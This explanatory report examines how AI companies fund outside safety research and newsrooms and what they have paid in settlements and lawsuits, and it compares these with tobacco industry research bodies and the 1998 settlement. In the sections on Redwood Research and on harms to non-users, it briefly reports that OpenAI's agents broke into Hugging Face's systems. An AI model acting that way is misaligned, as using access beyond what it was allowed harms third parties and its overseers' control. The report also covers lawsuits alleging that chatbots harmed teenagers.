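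By then the fund had lost its independent manager. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum, which the companies founded, now decides which dangers of their models to study with the remaining money. The 2025 grantees include groups that specialise in finding flaws, so there is no sign that the Forum has misused this power.

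### The fast grants and the computing pledge

In December 2023 OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million through OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could win a $150,000 fellowship, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI handled the applications itself and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. In the announcement, OpenAI set no conditions on publication and offered no special access to its models.

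Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a grants database, lists a large award from OpenAI's nonprofit to Harvard for superalignment research. But in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its own Superalignment team after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, counts it as the first of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years. In 2026 OpenAI started a fellowship for outside safety researchers, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*. Anthropic runs a similar programme that provides money, mentors and computing power, and its fellows usually publish their work.

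OpenAI had made the Superalignment team a much larger promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen people who said the team never received anything close to that and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

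OpenAI could have kept the pledge while spending little on it. The words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised fifth would be just over 1% of the total by July 2027. The wording also left open whether the team would have a fifth of the July 2023 computing power throughout the four years or only 5% of it each year.

In the summer of 2024, after five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Sam Altman wrote that it would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This version applies to a growing total, but it also includes work that OpenAI would have to do anyway, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let anyone check either version, and without them its reputation could not back the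 promise in the way Schelling described.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic and Amazon were among the first backers, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that also contributed. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which took the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total.

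UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a selection process run by government staff. AISI shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 teams that applied, helped them improve their proposals, and then used expert reviewers and a moderation board to choose 60. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence this process. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's money went to projects that reviewers had already vetted. But applicants knew that a company that had joined at the start could have scored their applications.

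Under the guidance, funders have no veto over publication, although each project's funding agreement contains the binding terms. Grantees are paid monthly in arrears after reporting on milestones, which is hard on small groups without savings. They can also get computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers, but the guidance includes no promise of access to unreleased models.

In February, UK AISI planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It later closed applications and wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

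### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants

Outsiders know least about the largest programme. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for cybersecurity, defence against engineered pandemics, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The model safety grants are meant to support independent testing organisations and ways to verify that companies deploy their models safely. If model safety received a quarter of the money, it would get at least $32.5 million, more than the AI Safety Fund, the fast grants and OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project combined.

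Zaremba promised to name the recipients soon, but the Foundation does not appear to have published a list by early December. Without one, outsiders cannot check whether grantees may publish freely or whether they get access to OpenAI's models. The Foundation's staff and board choose the grantees.

The Foundation has at least started to spend. It approved $1 billion in grants across all its programmes in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the tax filing obtained by The New York Times. That is far more than the $41 million it gave in 2025. It has met its $1 billion goal in approvals, but not yet in payments.

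### Compared with other money

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over a year, mostly for computing, or about $8 million an hour. The table compares the grants with that bill.

| Programme | Total | Who chooses the grantees | Time Anthropic's contracts take to cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million | Meridian at first, now the Frontier Model Forum | 1¼ hours |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | OpenAI | 1¼ hours |
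| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | UK AISI, with some rights for funders | 4½ hours |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | More than $130 million | The Foundation | 16 hours |

The comparison is a little unfair because computing power also serves customers and the companies' own safety teams. A fairer one would use each company's internal spending on safety research, but none appears to publish a comparable figure.

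Some large offers from companies consist of products rather than cash. OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence in September 2026, more than 130 times its gift to the Alignment Project, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the commitment as AI tools, training and technical aid. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI developer, offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its own service, Tinker (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A researcher who builds a project on one company's tools will find it harder to switch to another's.

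Philanthropy gives safety researchers more than AI companies do. Coefficient Giving gave the nonprofit Redwood Research a single $36 million grant, about as much as the whole Alignment Project. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

But this money is also tied to the AI industry. Tallinn, Schmidt and Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is wrong-way risk again, because an accident that sent AI shares down would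 also shrink the budgets of the people best able to investigate it.

### What research has found about industry money

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for academic research through its own council. Among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They argued that such grants improve a company's image, shape researchers' questions and help the company find sympathetic academics. The survey shows how common this funding is at four elite departments, but the argument about its effects rests on the analogy with tobacco. The survey also counts a professor who once received a small grant the same as one whose whole laboratory depends on a company.

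Later studies are much larger. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers that had other funding, and industry-funded papers increasingly cited one another. The money may have made the research more influential, or companies may have picked researchers who were already doing well.

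*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on which topics AI companies favour. It compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and did less research on problems after release, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, addictive features and copyright. Most of the company papers reported the companies' own research rather than work they paid others to do, but the grant programmes have similar priorities. They mainly fund alignment, testing, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and none prioritises copyright, over which many authors and publishers are suing AI companies. The Foundation's research on young people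 is a partial exception, because some lawsuits blame chatbots for harming them.

A 2026 study found a similar pattern in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues) found that half of such research in top journals had ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment, most of them undisclosed. Papers with ties paid less attention to the effects of the platforms' own design. This correlation doesn't show that the ties caused the difference, since researchers who are less interested in platform design may be more willing to work with platforms.

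None of these studies shows that a funder altered a finding, or that funded researchers reached more favourable conclusions than other researchers did about the same question. Medicine can test for this because many teams run similar drug trials. Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by funding source, and found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the others. AI research has no equivalent yet. It would need many teams, some with company money and some without, to test the same model for the same flaw.

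Honest researchers can still produce a misleading picture. Suppose companies pay eight teams to study whether models help terrorists and none to study whether models manipulate lonely users. Regulators will then have eight accurate papers on the first danger and may take the lack of papers on the second as a sign that it is minor.

### Newsrooms

OpenAI has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. It has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, according to *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026). Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, counted the People-First AI Fund and large grants passed on by two intermediaries, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. He sometimes consults for both intermediaries. His total leaves out several large one-off gifts.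 He found that Microsoft and Google had given far less, and Anthropic nothing so far.

In the first People-First round, outside advisers reviewed more than 3,000 applications and OpenAI's nonprofit board made the final decisions, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. Applicants needed annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. The unrestricted grants averaged about $200,000, which is 2% of a year's budget for the largest eligible group and 40% for the smallest. The 2026 round made community journalism one of three priorities, and the OpenAI Foundation let grantees use any company's AI tools or none.

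Tofel would still take OpenAI's money, because newsrooms need it and refusing some donors implies approval of the rest. But he assumes that OpenAI gives partly to market its products and soften demands for regulation and taxes, and he expects the money to stop one day, as Facebook's did. Publishers are also suing OpenAI, accusing it of training its models on their articles without permission.

Older evidence from journalism suggests that donors can change coverage without giving orders. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Scott, Bunce and Wright interviewed 74 journalists, funders and intermediaries. Foundations rarely tried to dictate stories, but their grants led journalists to produce longer pieces on subjects the foundations cared about and to do more administrative work. No comparable study of OpenAI's grants seems to exist. A researcher could do one by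 comparing how winning and rejected newsrooms covered OpenAI before and after the awards.

### The case for taking the money, and the safeguards

The companies' strongest defence is that there would be less safety research without their grants. The Alignment Project funded about 7% of its applicants. At its average grant of £450,000, OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 projects that would otherwise have waited for another funder or never started. Good projects are worth funding even if the donor also wants good publicity. OpenAI also argues that it makes sense to pay outsiders for much theoretical work because companies have no special advantage in it.

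This reply compares company money with no money, but the alternative could be public money. The sums are small enough for a government to replace. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that already gives public grants of up to £200,000. A tax on AI companies could pay for the same projects without letting the companies score applications or stop giving after a critical paper.

Until then, the terms of a grant matter a great deal. The clearest safeguard is in OpenAI's November 2026 commitment of $2 million to a network studying AI and children. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms protect the findings but not the choice of question, because OpenAI chose which subject to fund. Tofel recommends that newsrooms tell readers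 which AI company paid for a project, not just which intermediary, and put as much effort into investigating the companies as into adopting their tools.

Having outside bodies choose the grant recipients offers more protection, provided those bodies last. When Meridian closed, the AI Safety Fund returned to the industry, and the Alignment Project has run only one round of grants. A company could reduce both risks by paying several years of grants in advance to a body it cannot control, with a named successor if that body closes.

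Even with full public funding, researchers would depend on the companies for access to unreleased models. A critic who is refused access can still study the public version once it comes out, but by then millions of people may be using it.

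## What AI companies have paid for harm already done

Researchers and newsrooms get money only if a company or its partners choose them, but people a company has harmed can sue it. Authors sued Anthropic and obtained $1.5 billion, the largest known payment by a frontier AI company for harm it has caused.

### The authors' settlement

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. The following summer Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. He therefore found Anthropic at fault for how it acquired the books, before any customer had used Claude, and not for anything Claude wrote.

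Anthropic settled before a trial over the piracy. A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries and its owner had registered the U.S. copyright in time. About 482,000 of the millions of pirated books qualified. JND, a private claims administrator, processed the claims under the court's supervision. Owners filed claims for about 91% of the eligible books, at about $3,000 per book, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). That is roughly $1.3 billion before lawyers' fees, and authors often share the payment with their publishers. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval in July 2026. She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*.

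The authors did well because American copyright law does not require them to prove what they lost. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion. The settlement is 2% of that, but $3,000 per work is far more than an author earns from selling one copy. The settlement does not compensate authors for readers who switch to books written by AI.

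The settlement is stronger on commitment and independence than any voluntary fund so far. A judge approved the terms, and Anthropic cannot redirect the money. The settlement is worth only about 2% as much as Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, but the authors can enforce it.

Authors outside the settlement have a harder time because they may have to sue each company separately, which costs more than one joint suit. A group of writers including the journalist John Carreyrou tried to sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Perplexity and xAI together. A federal judge sided with the companies and told the writers to bring separate suits, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

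### Families suing over chatbots

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after the 16-year-old died by suicide. They allege ChatGPT had become his "confidant and therapist". They also say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material. They are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

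In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve such cases (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33, including one from a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died in April (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). None appears to have reached a verdict or a settlement.

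The families and OpenAI are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that its design was defective, however careful OpenAI was. If it is a service, they must show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care and breached it (Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, *Built to Blame*). In an earlier Florida case, a federal judge treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). That ruling does not bind the California court.

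Megan Garcia brought the Florida case against Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Google had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the case ended in a settlement. The parties do not appear to have published the amount, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was adequate, and families with similar claims learn little about what their own cases are worth.

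Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)), so Disney's bid would cover less than three months of losses. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, with a court hearing on December 3 and 4.

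If the court agrees, a family with an unpaid claim generally could not pursue the buyer. It would have to share what remained of the sale proceeds with the other creditors after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy were paid. A family with a strong case against a bankrupt start-up may therefore collect less than one with a weaker case against a rich company. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it is why it matters that Garcia also sued Google.

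### State lawsuits and broken pledges

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. The eight accuse the company mainly of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints allege that an unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research was part of a façade of safety.

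Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading the public, so a state may be able to punish a company for a pledge it didn't keep. This gives companies a reason to make vague pledges, since a state will find it easier to prove that a company broke a pledge of "20% over four years" than that it failed to "invest in safety". Civil penalties usually go to the state rather than to the people who were hurt, although states can also seek refunds for consumers. Opioid makers faced a similar mix of private and state suits.

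### Victims who never used the product

Some plaintiffs had no dealings with OpenAI. On February 10, 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the dead and injured filed seven suits in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of failing to report the shooter to the authorities after flagging the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Further suits in September alleged that public relations executives had overruled the safety team's advice to report the account, an allegation OpenAI disputes (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

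In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It would be harder for the company to claim ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, where it had flagged the account. This gives companies an incentive to monitor users less closely, because closer monitoring reveals more dangers that they might later have to answer for.

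OpenAI has admitted that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and no outside criminal was involved. A company can add up what it spends investigating a break-in and repairing its servers, so the main disputes in a claim would be whether OpenAI was careless and how much of the cost it should bear.

The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions, and Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. But a victory for the states would not by itself repay Hugging Face. Two companies can also settle a loss like this privately, with cash or free services, so the public lawsuits are weak evidence of whether OpenAI has offered Hugging Face any compensation.

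### Insurance and reserves

A company that loses a lawsuit normally turns to its insurers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay the authors.

The next month the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusion. These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI rather than those that build it. If a hospital's insurer will not cover harm from a chatbot's bad advice, an injured patient has more reason to seek compensation from the developer.

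Insurers worry that many AI losses could arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same model and one flaw makes them all claim in the same year, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Few insurers could survive that year, which helps explain why Anthropic doubts that the industry could cover a catastrophe.

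The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had discussed a "captive", an insurance company that a business owns and uses to cover its own risks. A captive is a somewhat stronger commitment than money earmarked on the company's own books, because an insurance regulator sets rules on how much capital it must hold. If it holds cash, it also avoids wrong-way risk. But a captive pays only what its owner owes, and the owner still decides how hard to fight each claim.

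### Claiming without a lawsuit

No frontier AI company appears to run an ongoing program that lets injured users claim compensation without suing. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped most of its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, though a court may refuse to apply such a cap to a claim over a death.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all offered to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, and to pay the resulting damages. A marketing firm with the right contract can therefore demand help if a photographer sues it, but a bereaved parent has no comparable contract. Companies offer this protection because it helps them sell their products, and they have no similar commercial reason to compensate strangers.

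A scheme to compensate injured users would need a written list of the injuries it covers, a decision-maker whom the company cannot remove, and access to the chat logs. It could pay a family within months, whereas the Raines have waited more than 15 months. OpenAI's lawyers would probably advise against such a scheme while the company is still arguing that its chatbot is not a product. Families would also have reason to be cautious, because a company would likely ask them to give up the right to sue in return for payment.

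### Why lost jobs rarely fit a lawsuit

Courts can make a company pay when a plaintiff can show who was harmed, who caused the harm and which legal duty the company broke, and the cases so far differ on all three.

| Harm | Can the victim show who caused it? | Did the company break a legal duty? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated books | Yes, from lists of the files | Yes, for the downloads | $1.5 billion settlement |
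| Deaths after chatbot use | Logs show the conversation, but the cause of a suicide is open to dispute | Disputed | Garcia settled privately; 33 coordinated cases pending against OpenAI |
| Shootings | Harder, because the gunman chose to act | Disputed | Pending |
| Lost jobs | Rarely | Usually not | No comparable settlement |

Being unable to prove which model took a job does not by itself defeat a claim for compensation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been injured by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, but they could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills. California's highest court let them recover damages from each company according to its share of the market. Under the same rule, a developer with 30% of the market might owe $9,000 to a translator who lost $30,000.

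But the drug was harmful, whereas the translator loses her job because the AI model translates well, as its maker promised. Her employer can usually replace her lawfully, and a developer does not normally break the law by selling something cheaper than her labour. American courts also rarely award damages for financial loss caused by carelessness unless the victim was injured, had property damaged or has a contract with the defendant.

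If an expert costs $50,000 and the worker lost $30,000, few lawyers will take the case. Joining thousands of workers in a class action would not solve this. A class action works when one answer settles a question for everybody, as it did in the case over the 482,000 books, but each layoff raises its own questions, such as whether the employer would have cut the job anyway and how soon the worker could have found another.

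People who fear widespread harm can ask a court to prevent it instead of seeking compensation. In November 2026 a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). A judge could order a halt without working out what each person has lost, but the order would not compensate anyone already out of work.

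## Tobacco: research bodies, the 1998 settlement and a new foundation

Cigarette companies have paid for remedies for more than 70 years, at first to avoid lawsuits and later because states had sued them. They set up a research body that they controlled, signed a settlement that courts can enforce, and in one case financed a foundation that called itself independent. The comparison with AI is limited because tobacco companies denied for decades that their product killed people, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI warn about theirs in public. But the tobacco money passed through arrangements much like the ones AI companies are building now.

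### The Frank Statement and the research council

In 1950 a landmark article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* linked smoking to lung cancer. As the evidence grew, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies turned to John W. Hill, the head of a powerful public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. Funding research could draw more attention to the scientists who doubted the link.

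On January 4, 1954, the companies ran an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They described people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business." They promised to fund research into tobacco and health, hire a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" to direct it, and appoint a board of outside scientists. This was strictly a pledge, because no smoker or government could have enforced it.

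The resulting body, renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, kept the visible part of the promise. Academic scientists on its board reviewed applications, and over four decades the council gave university researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the research was sound, but a lot of it was about the basic biology of disease, not whether cigarettes were killing people.

In 1990 Cummings and colleagues surveyed 77 scientists whom the council had funded the year before. Most of them believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. The grants do not seem to have changed their minds, but the companies did not need them to, because as long as the research went on, executives could tell Congress and juries that scientists were still studying the question.

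The council also paid for "special projects", which company lawyers chose without going through the scientific board. The lawyers wanted research that would help in court and scientists who might testify. Anyone who had examined only the board would have judged the council fairly independent. A test of independence therefore has to cover every way a fund spends money, including any it does not publicize.

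The federal government sued the companies in 1999, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006 in *United States v. Philip Morris*, finding a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public" (quoted in Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023, *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*). The 1998 settlement had already dissolved the council and two other industry bodies, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. Kessler barred the American companies from recreating the form or function of any of the three, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

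Kessler's ruling brought no money for smokers. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court held in 2005 that the racketeering law did not allow this. She instead ordered the companies to publish corrections, and they began in 2017, 63 years after the Frank Statement.

### Who wrote the reviews of passive smoking

Passive smoking research has a large comparison of company-funded and independent studies of the same question, but AI research has none. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. They counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if, for example, the author had taken its money or repeatedly spoken at its symposia.

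| Authors | Reviews | Reviews concluding that passive smoking is not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the industry | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Not affiliated | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Tobacco industry affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion. It multiplied the odds of finding no harm by about 88, although with so few reviews the true figure could be anywhere from 16 to 476.

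The companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, so the comparison doesn't prove that money changed anyone's opinion. That hardly matters to a regulator, because anyone who counted the conclusions of several reviews would have found a scientific controversy either way. People with industry ties wrote three-quarters of the reassuring reviews.

Readers often could not see those ties. P.N. Lee's 1992 book argued that the evidence against passive smoking was weak. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, called it misleading that the book did not disclose Lee's work as a consultant to the tobacco industry.

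A company could also shape a study by influencing its design. In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006; Richard Barnes, not Deborah) used internal documents to trace the history of the study, which had reported lower exposure to smoke at work than at home. From 1996 the industry cited it to argue that workplace restrictions were unnecessary. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) replied to the study's lead scientist in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, writing that RJ Reynolds had originated the project and exercised substantial control over it throughout.

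The published analysis pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which understated exposure in the unrestricted ones. For example, if workers breathe 10 units of smoke in an unrestricted office and 1 unit in a restricted one, a sample with equal numbers of each averages 5.5 units, little more than half the exposure in the unrestricted office. When Barnes and colleagues separated the two groups, they calculated that smoke-free workplaces would halve total exposure for people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most other people.

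### How the 1998 settlement calculates payments

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which had sued to recover what they spent on treating sick smokers. The states gave up those claims in return for about $206 billion over 25 years, and the payments continue after that, according to the American Lung Association. A smoker with lung cancer has no right to any of the money and still has to sue for compensation.

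The settlement text, which the Idaho Attorney General (2018) has published, sets a base payment of $9 billion a year from 2018. The amount rises each year by the rate of inflation or 3%, whichever is higher. It falls when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Leaving out some smaller adjustments:

payment = base × inflation factor × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − V ÷ V₁₉₉₇)]

V is the number of cigarettes the companies ship in a year, and V₁₉₉₇ is the number they shipped in 1997. If shipments fall by half, the expression in square brackets is 0.51 and the $9 billion payment falls to about $4.6 billion. After 24 years of 3% increases, the payment would be back to about $9.3 billion, but each dollar would be worth roughly half as much.

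The formula ties payments to current cigarette sales, but smoking causes disease decades later, so as people quit, the payments fall sooner than the hospital bills. The companies also raised prices by 45 cents a pack within days of signing. The increase discouraged smoking, which was one of the settlement's aims, but it meant that smokers, the people the industry had harmed, paid for much of the remedy.

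Manufacturers that had not signed the settlement could undercut those that had, so the signatories obtained another reduction in their payments. If their combined market share in the latest year is more than two percentage points below its 1997 level, each further point lost cuts the payment by 3%, up to 16⅔ further points. The cut applies only if a firm of economists finds that the settlement was a significant cause of the loss.

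In 2006 an arbiter made that finding. The major companies' share had fallen from 99.6% in 1997 to 92% in 2003, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Attorneys Generals to Guard Tobacco Funds* (2006). By those figures, the loss was 5.6 points and the reduction about 17%. Pew reported that the companies had grounds to try to withhold about $1.2 billion of a $6.5 billion payment.

A state could protect its full share by passing and diligently enforcing a law that "effectively and fully neutralizes the cost disadvantages" of the companies that had signed. States that did not would lose more, because they would absorb the reductions that the others escaped. This gave each state a financial reason to defend the market share of the companies it had sued, which is a form of capture even though nobody bribed an official or threatened to stop a grant.

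The settlement gives the states little protection if a company collapses. Each signatory owes only its own share, so the surviving companies do not have to cover a bankrupt rival's debts. A signatory's affiliates owe nothing under the agreement, and a company that sells no cigarettes in one year owes no payment the next. The states would still gain something if smokers switched to the survivors' brands.

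### Where the states' money went

The states did not have to spend the settlement on smoking. *The Master Settlement Agreement*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes money that states "may choose to use" for prevention. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, states planned to spend $728.6 million in fiscal year 2026 on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit, or 3.4% of the $21.7 billion they expected from the settlement and tobacco taxes combined. Only Maine met the spending level that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends, and 17 states spent less than a tenth of it.

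The adequacy ratio for prevention is 0.22, measured against the $3.3 billion that the CDC recommends for all the states combined. Tobacco companies spend about 12 times as much on marketing as the states spend on prevention. Smoking also costs the country more than $241 billion a year in health care, so the ratio would be only 0.09 even if the states spent all $21.7 billion on treating smokers.

State governments can reasonably defend spending settlement money on schools or roads. They sued because they had already paid smokers' medical bills, so the settlement partly repaid taxpayers, and this spending did not break the agreement. Several states also borrowed against future payments to get cash early, so bondholders had to be paid before later legislatures could use the money. But the attorneys general had presented the settlement to the public as a way of reducing smoking, and no clause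 required the states to use it for that.

Independence from the companies was therefore not enough. The tobacco companies cannot redirect the states' money, yet legislatures did so every year.

### The foundation that the companies could not control

The settlement did set aside money for one body with a fixed purpose. The American Legacy Foundation, now Truth Initiative, opened in 1999 to discourage young people from smoking and teach the public about tobacco. The companies paid for it but had no say in choosing its directors. The national associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislators each chose two, and those six chose five more with expertise in medicine, child psychology or public health.

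| Payment to the foundation | Amount before adjustments | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Base payments | $25 million a year | After ten payments, in 2008 |
| Public education payments | $250 million in 1999, then $300 million a year | After five payments, in 2003 |
| Later education payments | $300 million a year from 2004 | Due only if the signatories held at least 99.05% of the market the year before |

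The first two rows total $1.7 billion, which made the "truth" campaign possible. The campaign began nationally in February 2000 and targeted rebellious teenagers. Its advertisements attacked the companies instead of lecturing smokers. In one of the first, young people piled body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters.

Cheryl Healton, then the foundation's president, testified in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. Cheryl G. Healton* (2005) that Philip Morris had accused the foundation of breaking the settlement and threatened to stop paying. The new board narrowly voted to take the advertisements off the air, then put them back a few weeks later. Healton had a stake in the dispute, but her testimony quotes letters from the time.

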